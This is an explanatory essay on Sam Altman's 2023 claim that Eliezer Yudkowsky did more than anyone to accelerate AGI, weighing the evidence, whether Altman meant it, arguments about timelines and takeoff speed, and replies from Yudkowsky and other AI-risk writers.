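# Sam Altman's 2023 claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate AGI

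## What Altman wrote in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and OpenAI's declared aim is to build it. Yudkowsky, an American researcher and the best-known writer on the danger of AGI, had by then argued for about twenty years that AGI, or the stronger systems likely to follow it, could kill everybody.

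Altman gave three reasons. He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was still a disreputable subject, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The list ends in "etc.", so Altman may have had others in mind. In a follow-up, he added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for his work.

The first of these two posts (together, the remark) appears in full, with its date, in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), an issue of an online newsletter. The evidence for the follow-up is weaker. Bloomberg quoted part of it in a newsletter of early March 2023, which a blog reprinted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology*. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the press, quoted the identical passage when it attacked the Bloomberg piece, so the reprint is very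 probably faithful. But both texts depend on the same Bloomberg writer. Only the five words about deserving the prize are Altman's. The phrase "might someday" is Bloomberg's paraphrase, so readers have to rely on Bloomberg for how firmly Altman put the point.

The immediate reason for Altman's remark is unclear. Neither Smoking Robot nor Bloomberg linked it to a particular event, and both treated it as part of a public quarrel that had been going on for some months.

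### The people, the companies and the terms

Before OpenAI, Altman ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains start-ups. He founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk and several others, as a non-profit that was supposed to make AI safer. The company later adopted a for-profit model and raised billions of dollars. When Altman wrote the remark, OpenAI had been famous to the public for about two months, since it released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

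DeepMind is an AI company founded in London in 2010 with the same aim as OpenAI, to build general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. DeepMind and OpenAI became the leading rivals in the field, so helping both come into existence would be significant.

Altman wrote that DeepMind needed funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window". The Overton window, an idea Joseph Overton used in American policy analysis in the 1990s, is the range of opinions a person can voice at a given time without losing their standing. Around 2010, a scientist or investor who spoke seriously of machines as intelligent as people risked looking like a crank. This matters to Altman's argument because an introduction or recommendation helps a company more when few investors are willing to fund it.

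Yudkowsky has no formal education beyond childhood. TIME described him as a decision theorist (someone who studies which choices are rational) and a founder of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers want. From 2006 he wrote several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and from 2009 on LessWrong, which he founded. He also wrote a very long and widely read Harry Potter fan fiction. Many people who later worked on AI, on either side of the dispute, first learned about the subject from this writing.

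Yudkowsky's warnings mostly concern superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, while Altman's remark is about AGI. The two are linked by the expectation that an AGI could do AI research itself and so lead to much stronger systems. Writers on the subject call this transition the takeoff. People would have little chance to correct a mistake if the takeoff lasted days or weeks, and more if it lasted many years. To someone who expects a fast takeoff, hastening AGI is nearly the same as hastening superintelligence.

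### From advocate to critic

Yudkowsky started out as an enthusiast for AI. If Altman had made his claim about the Yudkowsky of 1999, it would not have seemed odd, and Yudkowsky might have taken it as a compliment. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he argued that humanity's task was to produce something smarter than itself, and soon. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit meant to speed up the development of AI.

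Yudkowsky explained the reasoning, and what he came to think was wrong with it, in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. As a young man he had supposed that intelligence and goodness go together. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far better than ours would discover which more reliably than we could, and would act on what it found. On that view, a superintelligence needs no safeguards, and the only danger is delay, because people keep dying of causes it could remove.

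Yudkowsky changed his mind over roughly the first three years of the new institute. He started with a side question about what an AI should do if there were no objective morality for it to discover, and while working on it he gradually stopped believing that there was one. He came to see intelligence as skill in bringing about outcomes of any kind, and concluded that this skill does not determine which outcomes an AI pursues. A superintelligence whose goals left people out would have no reason to spare them, and would have uses for the matter and energy they live on. Its makers would have to give it the right goals beforehand, with no second attempt if they got them wrong. He also concluded that his earlier plan could have ended the world if it had worked.

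For years after this, he still wanted superintelligence built, but by people who had first solved the problem of its goals, and he hoped his own institute would be the one to do it. The institute concentrated on the risks from 2005 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Newspapers know him for the position that everyone should stop, which he took only in the 2020s. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, so anything he did for either came before he called for a stop, when he was telling people both that superintelligence was the most important thing that would ever happen and that a careless attempt at it would be fatal. A listener could easily remember the first claim and not the second.

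### December 2022 to March 2023

On 5 December 2022, five days after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky replied publicly to a post by Altman. Smoking Robot reproduced the reply, in which Yudkowsky wrote, "So far as I can remember, we've never met," and wondered "what other heroes" Altman had in mind. This suggests that Altman had just written something about meeting one's heroes. If the two men had never met, then any influence Yudkowsky had on Altman, or on the decision to start OpenAI seven years earlier, came through his writing or through other people.

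According to NewsBusters' copy of the post, Altman wrote on 26 December that he expected "scary moments as we move towards AGI-level systems" and serious disruption. But he thought the benefits could be so great that the difficulties were well worth facing. He made his remark about Yudkowsky on 3 February.

Later in February Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. He said he had lost nearly all hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly. He also said that after OpenAI was founded, he had cried alone late at night and thought, "We will not rise above." Altman made his remark on 3 February, before the interview, so he cannot have been responding to it, although accounts of the quarrel often mention the two together.

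A few days after the interview, Altman posted a badly lit photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes, a former partner of Musk's. Smoking Robot, which dated the post to a Thursday night, suspected the photograph was fake, partly because of that December reply. Bloomberg and TIME later treated it as genuine. So the two men had met by the end of February, but nobody has established whether they had met before the remark.

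The exact date of the interview is less certain than the order of events. NewsBusters dated the podcast to 23 February, the last Thursday of the month. That date doesn't fit, because the photograph was posted a few days after the interview, on a Thursday in February. The interview probably came out earlier that week.

In early March, a Bloomberg newsletter brought the quarrel to general readers, presenting it as the personal side of a wider split in Silicon Valley between people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity within a couple of decades and people who looked forward to abundance. Altman declined to comment and has not elaborated on the remark.

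### Five statements in one remark

People who argue about the remark are often arguing about different parts of it. It comes apart into five statements:

1. Yudkowsky interested many people in AGI.
2. He helped DeepMind get funded.
3. He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.
4. He accelerated AGI more than anyone else.
5. This may prove to have been a good thing.

The first three claims are about events, such as whether someone read an essay and changed careers, or introduced a founder to an investor. Letters, memoirs, interviews and dates can settle these questions, at least in principle, whether or not Altman was joking. The claims vary in strength, however. Yudkowsky "helped" DeepMind get funded if he was of some use, but he was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI only if the founders would have decided otherwise, or much later, without him. That is harder to show because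 it requires evidence of what people would have done without Yudkowsky, as well as what they did.

Statement 4 is a ranking. Supporting it requires a measure of acceleration, presumably how many months or years earlier AGI arrives because of a given person. That measure is needed for Yudkowsky and for everyone else with a claim, including the scientists who invented the methods, the engineers who built the chips and the investors who paid for them. Altman's three grounds could all be true even if many people had accelerated AGI more than Yudkowsky did. Altman marked the ranking as opinion with "IMO" but presented the grounds as fact, introducing them with "certainly".

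Statement 5, the last, is a value judgement. It assumes that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI to some degree and calls that possibly good. It doesn't depend on the ranking in statement 4, since a person can deserve thanks for helping to bring something about without having done the most. The ranking doesn't support it either, since Yudkowsky could accept statement 4 as true and consider it a severe criticism of himself.

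Later the same month, Altman published an argument under his company's name for how an earlier AGI might help peace. The idea sounds like mockery to someone who has only heard the warnings. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) distinguishes between AGI coming soon or late (short or long timelines) and between a slow or fast takeoff afterward. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. If they were right, and Yudkowsky had brought AGI closer, he might have made the world safer, whatever he intended.

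*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders who tried to make the strongest case for this view, breaks the reasoning into four steps. First, a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer than a fast one, because safety research and government have time to keep up and each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. Second, such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a handful of companies, all Western, led the field at the time, and most acknowledged the risk, so they could more easily agree to slow down. There was also less of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power large enough for AI to improve abruptly once somebody finds the right methods. Third, a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on the powerful systems. Fourth, people can survive such a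 takeoff.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. According to the post, long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, if they were possible. The argument therefore treats early AGI as a drawback worth accepting only if it makes takeoff slower. The two writers did not fully accept the argument themselves, and they admitted that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge its fourth step.

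A commenter under the post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but that a company like OpenAI can make AGI come sooner. Another reader replied by comparing two hypothetical worlds. In the "EY World" (Yudkowsky's initials), the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1 per cent if the companies hold back and zero if they speed up. In the other world, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so the chance is 5 per cent if they hold back and 50 per cent if they speed up. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 per cent if the companies speed up and 3 per cent if they hold back.

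On those figures, holding back is the better choice only for someone at least about 98 per cent sure of living in the EY World. But the commenter made the figures up for illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that haste raises the odds of survival from 5 to 50 per cent in the second world. Anyone who doubts that tenfold increase has no reason to accept the conclusion. Yudkowsky is almost certain that we live in the EY World, where whoever hastened AGI took away what little chance of survival there was.

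## Whether he meant it

According to Bloomberg's newsletter of March 2023, Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, that is, posting the remark merely to provoke.

Later journalists have mostly taken Altman at his word. A profile of Yudkowsky in the Indian newspaper DT Next cited both posts as signs of his influence on the industry. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* said Altman "credited" him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The New Statesman (2025), which considers Yudkowsky unserious, used the prize sentence as proof that the wrong people admire him. It also said Altman suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the prize, while Bloomberg had reported only that he might someday deserve it.

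### Four ways to read it

Altman may have been praising Yudkowsky. If so, he believed his three grounds, believed the ranking at least loosely, and thought the result was good or might turn out to be. We would expect him to be able to defend the grounds if asked. He would also probably have said elsewhere that hastening AGI can be good, since otherwise the compliment makes no sense.

Altman may instead have been mocking Yudkowsky without asserting anything, as someone might tell a lifelong teetotaller that nobody has done more for the breweries. Such mockery usually relies on exaggeration and includes little detail, because its point doesn't depend on the facts.

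Altman may also have believed his own taunt. He may have thought that Yudkowsky really had brought AGI closer, and said so because he knew it would hurt. If so, the grounds he gave should be real and chosen to embarrass Yudkowsky, and there should be some sign that he was irritated with Yudkowsky or people like him. He need not have thought the acceleration was good.

The remaining possibility is that Altman made the remark because it was useful to OpenAI. If its best-known critic inspired the company, the company looks like a product of concern about AI, and the critic looks partly responsible for what he condemns. If that was Altman's purpose, the remark should emphasize OpenAI, and he should have returned to the theme as criticism of the company grew. But this motive would be little evidence of what he believed, since he could have had it whether he was praising Yudkowsky or taunting him.

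### The wording

The three grounds Altman gave are the best evidence that he wasn't merely mocking Yudkowsky. A joke about a doomsayer speeding up doom doesn't need them, yet Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and explained why that help was valuable at the time. This ground, at least, has outside support, since The Spectator also reports that Yudkowsky played a part in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Altman also included himself among the people Yudkowsky had got interested in AGI ("many of us"), and someone who only wants to ridicule a person seldom admits to having been influenced by him.

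The reasons Altman gave for his claim are less helpful in showing whether he meant it as praise or as a taunt. An admirer might have mentioned Yudkowsky's most obvious achievement, persuading many people to take the danger of AI seriously. Altman listed only things that Yudkowsky had reason to regret. But the post was about acceleration, so its examples would naturally be about that too.

The "IMO" in Altman's tweet is weak evidence that he sincerely ranked Yudkowsky first. People usually hedge opinions they hold, and a pure joke needs no hedge. But many people on Twitter type "IMO" out of habit, and a straight-faced joke might include it too.

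The prize sentence is the main evidence for irony. It sounds like a deliberate insult to suggest a peace prize for bringing AGI closer when the recipient believes AGI will probably kill everyone. But this is also the least documented part of the remark, with only five of Altman's own words on record. If he wrote something close to Bloomberg's "might someday", he was making a conditional prediction, which would be an odd way to sneer. He mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize again in September 2026, in connection with a possible agreement between the United States and China. If he was serious then, he doesn't use the prize only as a joke, but a comment about a different subject three and a half years later is weak evidence of his tone in 2023.

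### What else he said and did that winter

The December 2022 exchange about "heroes" is open to very different readings without Altman's own post. If he wrote that he was glad to meet his heroes, he may have sincerely admired Yudkowsky. If he repeated the proverb that one should never meet them, he was complaining about somebody, and Yudkowsky's answer that the two had never met reads like a dry denial that he was the hero in question. The exchange shows only that Yudkowsky was already needling Altman, and perhaps Altman him, two months before the remark.

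Altman's January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos is more informative. An audience member asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman answered that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work. In the same answer he said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. He seems to have meant that people who imagine a murderous machine are describing their own minds.

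Within weeks of the remark, Altman made a condescending joke about traditional AI safety thinkers, and Yudkowsky is the most traditional of them. The joke is a sign of the irritation we would expect if the remark was a taunt. One reader of the transcript complained that Altman was inventing an opponent to be angry with. Another called the comment dismissive and annoying, though they allowed that the people Altman disagreed with were often overconfident too. A third pointed out that he was speaking off the cuff. But the answer containing the joke also makes it hard to believe that Altman regarded the whole subject as a joke.

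Before publishing *Planning for AGI and beyond* that month, Altman sent a draft to the man who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, who replied with detailed comments. Altman changed some wording in response, though the critic thought he had not engaged with the main disagreements. This suggests that Altman took this school of thought seriously without accepting its conclusions, which fits reading his claim about Yudkowsky as praise or a taunt much better than reading it as contempt.

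The photograph with Yudkowsky and Grimes is similarly ambiguous. Yudkowsky agreed to pose, so relations cannot have been very bad. But Altman posted the picture soon after the Bankless interview, and he may have enjoyed the effect. Smoking Robot wrote that Altman had "fired back" at Yudkowsky and was also taking a swipe at Musk, who had been criticising Altman, though it also said the picture had confused people on Reddit and in the replies. The picture dates from late February, so it is better evidence of how the two men got on afterwards than of what Altman meant on 3 February.

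Bloomberg gave Altman a chance to explain the claim, but he declined to comment. If he had meant it as a compliment, he could easily have said so, especially since Yudkowsky was wondering in public whether it was one. But chief executives often decline requests from journalists, so his refusal is only weak evidence that he didn't mean it as praise.

It is stronger evidence against the idea that he was running a publicity campaign. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a general version of that suspicion, quoting another writer, Brian Chau. Chau's theory is that a company convinces no one by boasting that it is exciting, but sounds both modest and exciting when it confesses to being dangerous. Alexander was unsure whether this was too cynical. He noted that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, long before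 it had much to sell.

Acknowledging a debt to Yudkowsky would suit such a strategy, because it implies that OpenAI's founders understood the danger from the beginning. But if that was the plan, Altman did little to carry it out. He mentioned OpenAI last of his three grounds, after a rival company, and he passed up the chance to repeat the point to a large business audience. Yudkowsky may have gained the most from the remark in print. DT Next cited it to show that a man some dismiss as a crank is a central figure in the history of AI.

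Altman probably believed the three grounds more or less as he wrote them, and probably enjoyed the irony of addressing them to Yudkowsky. It's harder to say whether he also thought Yudkowsky had done the world a service. That depends on whether he believed bringing AGI closer could make people safer.

### How haste could make AGI safer

He did hold such a view and had stated it before he wrote the remark. When Loizos asked him in January how far away AGI was, he said the question was getting harder to answer and set out the four combinations of timelines and takeoff that he later used in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

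| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI comes soon and improves gradually. Altman's safest case. | AGI comes soon and superintelligence follows almost at once. People have little time before or after. |
| **Long timelines** | AGI comes late and improves gradually. People have the most time, if this case is achievable. | AGI comes late and then improves suddenly, perhaps because computing power has piled up in the meantime. |

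Altman said that a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff was the one he thought we were heading for, the safest one, and the one he most hoped for. That the three coincide is convenient for the head of an AI company. One reader of the transcript was puzzled that Altman had said "safest" rather than "best". Many people want AGI soon for its benefits, such as cures for diseases, and are willing to accept some risk to get them. Altman was making the stronger claim that an early AGI lowers the risk itself. The case for a peace prize also depends on the stronger claim, because the prize isn't awarded for getting useful products to market quickly.

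In the same interview he gave a second reason to welcome progress. He said many people see work on capabilities (making AI more able) and work on alignment as separate, and think researchers are bad if they do the first and good if they do the second. Altman thought the two were almost the same, and that deep learning, the method behind systems like ChatGPT, would solve the problems of both. Someone who thinks this will not see a contradiction in thanking a safety advocate for speeding up AI. He was more careful in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he still called the separation a false dichotomy but added that safety needed to progress faster relative to capability than it had been.

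OpenAI's published case rests largely on the value of experience. The company wanted to release gradually stronger systems so that people could get used to them and governments could regulate them while mistakes would still do little harm. It hoped to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. But this is an argument for small steps, which can be taken slowly. Alexander pointed out that a company that took the reasoning seriously would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was expected to announce its next model, GPT-4, within months.

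Alexander tried to explain the hurry by reconstructing three more arguments he had heard in debates on the subject. He admitted that he was guessing at OpenAI's reasons.

One argument is about the race between companies. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use that lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from using bad language. Slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two years to study systems that might design weapons, which would be far more useful. So the careful developers should keep going at full speed for now.

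Another argument is about computing power and expands on the overhang argument. Alexander imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, which they probably could not. Safety depends on how long it takes to get from one to the other. If researchers have already found the best methods by the time the first AI appears, it can improve only by using more computers. Buying them takes time and attracts attention, and a developer who has just spent $100 million on machines cannot raise a billion overnight. But if research has lagged behind, the first AI may discover better methods by itself and reach an IQ of 1,000 on the machines it already has, before anybody notices.

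The last argument is that faster progress now might give more warning of uncontrollable systems. At some point an AI may do something frightening enough that governments and scientists finally respond. It would be better if this happened five years before those systems arrive than five months before.

All three arguments are for giving up time now to gain time later, and Alexander doubted all three. He wrote that the leads companies gain by going fast don't last. DeepMind thought it was ahead until OpenAI caught up, and a few months after OpenAI's successes several other companies had comparable systems. The alignment researchers he had spoken to already had more than enough to study in existing models. He also argued that the trade works only if companies that have raced for years start acting responsibly at the critical moment and governments react sensibly to a crisis, whereas the loss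 of time now is certain. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 as AI advanced, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he thought the forecasters had overreacted.

These objections seem to me to make Altman's position doubtful, but not insincere. People with no stake in OpenAI have also held it. *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman about which of the four cases is safest, although its writer would slow AI progress if possible. The writer would also probably not go back in time to prevent the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone who would not prevent their founding has no strong reason to blame Yudkowsky for helping them begin, and might even thank him.

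### OpenAI and the compute overhang

The argument about computing power fits Yudkowsky best. Any help he gave DeepMind and OpenAI came by 2015. Throughout those years, manufacturers were improving computer chips for customers who had no interest in AGI. If serious work on AGI had started ten years later, researchers might have found the decisive methods when far more powerful machines were already available, and AI capabilities might have jumped suddenly. By getting people interested early, Yudkowsky would have given the methods time to develop alongside the machines.

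This argument only works on a particular understanding of "overhang", and readers of Altman's essay disagreed about which one he meant. To some, short timelines seemed to imply a large overhang, because a company that could build AGI this year would do so while the world was still spending only a fraction of what it could on computers, leaving the AGI plenty of room to grow. Others thought Altman was comparing the present with a future in which research had stopped for a decade while chips kept improving, so that an AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. One reader observed that "long timelines" covers two situations. Researchers might work steadily for ten years and use new machines as they arrive, or they might stop for ten years, then start again and succeed almost immediately. Only the second builds up an overhang, so the argument counts against a long pause in research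 much more than against slow research.

A more damaging objection is that OpenAI itself adds to the supply of computing power. It spends revenue from its products on chips, which encourages manufacturers to make more. In the January interview Altman praised Microsoft for its skill at building very large supercomputers, on which OpenAI relied. In early 2024 the press reported that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand AI chip manufacturing. Critics asked why anyone who feared an excess of computing power would try to add to it, and some concluded that the overhang argument was an excuse for what Altman wanted to do anyway.

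Altman soon afterwards dismissed the $7 trillion plan as a ludicrous rumour and said that he had only been playing along with a joke. That answers the objection to the figure but not the general point, because OpenAI needs more computing power for each generation of its models and pays others to provide it. A better reply is that chips already in use are not an overhang, since none sit idle if AI companies run every machine they can get. But when somebody finds a method that needs far fewer machines, those built for the old method become surplus, and the more OpenAI has encouraged people to build, the larger that surplus will be.

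OpenAI's statements also show some unease about speed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could cause it to change its plans for releasing products. Its paper on GPT-4 described holding the model back partly for fear of speeding up competitors. A company that saw acceleration as a plain benefit would have had no reason to do either. At most, we can attribute to Altman in February 2023 the belief that some kinds of acceleration are good in some circumstances, which is enough for a sincere "might someday" but not for an unconditional tribute.

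### What Altman has said since

Statement 5, that the acceleration may prove to have been a good thing, rests mainly on a slow takeoff. In the spring of 2023 Altman told a reporter to expect a "very slow takeoff", and in June 2025 he published a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", whose title suggests the same outlook. (The singularity is an old name for the point at which technology outgrows human abilities.)

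By July 2025 Altman was also giving a different reason for haste. When the podcaster Theo Von asked him whether developers should slow down, he described a race in which somebody else would move quickly if OpenAI did not, and the people most mindful of the consequences might lose control of AI (Fortune, 2025). This argument justifies speed for OpenAI given that rivals exist, so it cannot justify helping to create those rivals. Two of Altman's three grounds for praising Yudkowsky are that he helped create two of them.

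In February 2026 Altman said the takeoff would be faster than he had thought. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he was thinking about what might come after superintelligence, and that he said it was the first time in more than a decade he had considered "what is the next thing". He would be unlikely to start thinking about that if he believed superintelligence was far away.

This matters a good deal for statement 5. If AGI comes soon and the takeoff is fast, the world is in the top right-hand corner of the table, where people have the least time to react, and by Altman's own reasoning whoever hastened AGI made things worse. But "faster than he had thought" means faster than a very slow takeoff, and a transition of several years could fit that description and still leave time to react. Altman has moved towards the case he considered more dangerous, without saying that we are in it.

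In September 2026 Altman supported pacing the development of AI. This was probably not a reversal, though it looks like one. He had written in 2023 that developers would likely need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and under the race argument the leaders should also save their delay for the end. If the slowdown happens and works, someone could still claim that an early start was worth it, because it gave the companies real systems to worry about while they were few enough to reach an agreement. If they can't slow down, the plan will have failed at the step that Alexander most distrusted. So statement 5 is still possible, but it has less support than it had in 2023. None of this shows what Altman felt when he wrote the claim, since a person can sincerely praise someone because of a forecast that he later revises.

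### Tone and truth

The remark looks to me like a taunt that Altman believed, and it included a compliment that he may also have meant. Empty mockery seems much less likely, because he gave detailed grounds for the claim and had defended short timelines in public a few weeks earlier. I'm less sure how much of the compliment was sincere, and Altman may not have known himself.

Altman's sincerity doesn't settle whether his historical claims are true. If Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, he did so whether Altman mentioned it out of gratitude or spite. Altman could also have been sincere in calling him "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI and still be wrong, because he was one of several founders and was describing, seven years later, what had moved all of them. Newspapers that write that Altman "credited" Yudkowsky treat the remark as praise, and readers can easily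 take the word to mean that the claims are true.

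## How Yudkowsky and other risk writers replied

Yudkowsky's only known reply to the remark itself was to Bloomberg. He said he could not tell whether Altman was trolling him, and he neither accepted nor disputed Altman's three grounds.

Bankless (2023) premiered its interview with Yudkowsky on 20 February, seventeen days after Altman's remark. The hosts asked about Bard, which Google announced on 6 February, so they must have recorded the interview after the remark too. Yudkowsky spoke bitterly and at some length about OpenAI's founding, but he didn't mention the remark or say that he had played any part in the founding. Readers can only infer his view of the remark from his opinion of OpenAI and his scattered comments about the effects of his own work.

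### His case against OpenAI

Yudkowsky was already severely critical of OpenAI in 2021. In an online thread about how much respect billionaires deserve, he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, and that the net effect of each of their lives was their share of that harm, "plus a rounding error". The thread was about Musk, but the judgement applies equally to Altman.

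On the podcast, Yudkowsky traced this view to a conference on the risk of an AI disaster that Musk had attended. He had hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the problem, starting with one who understood some of the technology. Instead, the conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

Yudkowsky objected mainly to OpenAI's commitment to openness. Its founders wanted to share the technology so that no small elite would control it. Yudkowsky thinks this misjudges the danger, because nobody, elite or not, knows how to control such a system. He also thinks openness would be fatal even if somebody found a way. He expects any safe system to depend on its makers deliberately limiting how much thinking it can apply to a task, and anyone with a copy could remove those limits and destroy the world. Musk had compared building AI to summoning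 a demon, and Yudkowsky said that Musk's solution was to put a summoning circle in every household. He thinks Musk chose openness because his friends had started calling him a Luddite.

By 2023 OpenAI was selling its technology rather than giving it away, which Yudkowsky considered an improvement, but not enough of one. In a follow-up session with the podcast's listeners, he complained that the company was generating hype and drawing more money into the field, and had alarmed Google into calling back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. If he were dictator of OpenAI, he said, he would rename it ClosedAI, end the partnership with Microsoft if the contract allowed, and sell quietly to businesses. He would then try to build systems that were easier to align instead of more powerful ones. He expected that to fail too, but thought it a more dignified way to fail.

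Yudkowsky and Altman therefore agree that founding OpenAI was enormously important but disagree about whether it was good. Yudkowsky's account leaves out the link Altman asserted between Yudkowsky's writing and the decision to start the company. In his version, Musk heard the warning and responded to it in the wrong way. Someone could reply that this is how Yudkowsky could have been "critical in the decision" without taking part in it, since a founder who had never heard the warning might not have founded anything. Yudkowsky hasn't said whether he accepts that.

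### What he concedes about his own influence

Altman's first reason was that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI. Yudkowsky has not responded to this directly, but he believes that such interest can do harm. When a host asked him whether OpenAI was the most advanced project he knew of, he said it wasn't, and refused to name the one that was because listeners might want to work there. He asked anyone who thought of an alternative to current AI methods not to tell the world about it. He also said that if he had a billion dollars, he might bribe researchers to leave public AI development for somewhere like an island, even if they discovered nothing there. He presumably thinks, then, that whoever attracted talented people to the field did some damage.

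He also expected the interview to do more harm than good, because listeners would come away with bright ideas of their own. He advised people to avoid making things worse, and admitted that this was not much of a message, "especially when you're pointing people at the field at all". That admission is the closest he came to granting Altman's point. However, he was talking about publicity in general, and did not indicate how many people he thought he had attracted over the years or what they had gone on to build.

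Yudkowsky also claimed some credit. He said that he and MIRI were part of the reason the world was not walking blindly into the danger, but that most of MIRI's lines of research had not succeeded. Any awareness of the danger he created and any acceleration he caused would have come largely from the same essays and talks. Assessing his overall influence would require weighing the two effects against each other, and Yudkowsky has not estimated the size of either.

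Yudkowsky's later conduct suggests he didn't regard his own publicity as a disaster. He had announced in April 2022 that MIRI's new aim was to die with dignity, and he decided to spend his time telling people not to build advanced AI. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" on the podcast, and that when people listened he "doubled down". He went on many more podcasts, gave a TED talk and wrote an article calling for a total halt to development, which governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

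Even if Yudkowsky believed that he had accelerated AGI more than anyone, he might still have had reason to keep talking. His message had changed since DeepMind and OpenAI began, and "don't build it" is much harder for an ambitious listener to take as an invitation than his earlier message was. The companies also existed by then, so one more enthusiast made less difference. Yudkowsky could consistently believe that his early work did harm and that his recent work does good, but he has not said that he believes his early work did harm.

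Some people think Yudkowsky has admitted this. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that "by his own admission" he had mainly got a great many people interested in AI, helped both OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. The commenter didn't quote him, so the supposed admission is hearsay unless the original statement turns up. Someone who replied vaguely remembered Yudkowsky saying things like that, but in the one tweet they could reconstruct, he blamed Musk for wrecking a situation in which everyone had been getting along. The supposed admission follows Altman's three grounds so closely that the commenter may have been remembering Altman's words as Yudkowsky's.

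### Those who think he had little effect

Direct replies to the remark from other well-known risk writers are hard to find. None has come to light from Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time; his colleague Rob Bensinger; Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong; or the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander. Less prominent people made most of the relevant arguments, which concern the broader claim that the whole movement to warn about AI helped create the industry. Some of these arguments predate Altman's post.

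One position is that the risk writers were too obscure to have accelerated anything. Alexander wrote in his essay on OpenAI that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s were trying above all to avoid a race. He said they wanted to leave DeepMind alone to proceed slowly, until Musk destroyed the plan by founding OpenAI. A reader objected that chip makers, the big technology companies and academics were never part of any such plan, and that risk writers greatly overrate how well known they were before about 2022. The reader mentioned an extremely knowledgeable fourth-year doctoral student who had needed to ask what alignment was.

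This is a reasonable correction if Altman's "many of us" meant AI researchers in general. He more likely meant the few people who founded, funded or joined companies aiming at AGI. Yudkowsky could have influenced them greatly even if most AI researchers had never heard of him, and an anecdote about a doctoral student has no bearing on whether he did. The journalist Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes his influence on an investor and on one of DeepMind's founders.

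Another reader of Alexander's essay doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than twelve months. This is a better argument for a small effect because it holds even if Yudkowsky influenced the founders. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by a year at most, then his part in starting the company brought it forward by less than a year. But the reader gave no reasons for the figure.

### Those who think he did great harm

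People were saying that the warnings had backfired well before Altman's post. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, relayed the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI overall. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and the Spectator calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind it. Berger said that Nielsen was not necessarily right, and that the acceleration was not clearly bad, but that he hadn't seen the movement grapple with the possibility. He had reason to raise it, since his own foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

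Later that year, a writer on a forum for effective altruists combined this with Yudkowsky's verdict that the launch of OpenAI did so much damage that everything else in its founders' lives was negligible by comparison. If that was true, the writer argued, even a small part in making AI safety popular would outweigh whatever good the safety movement had done. The writer asked why people who took Yudkowsky seriously still endorsed ordinary jobs at OpenAI instead of trying to cut off its funding.

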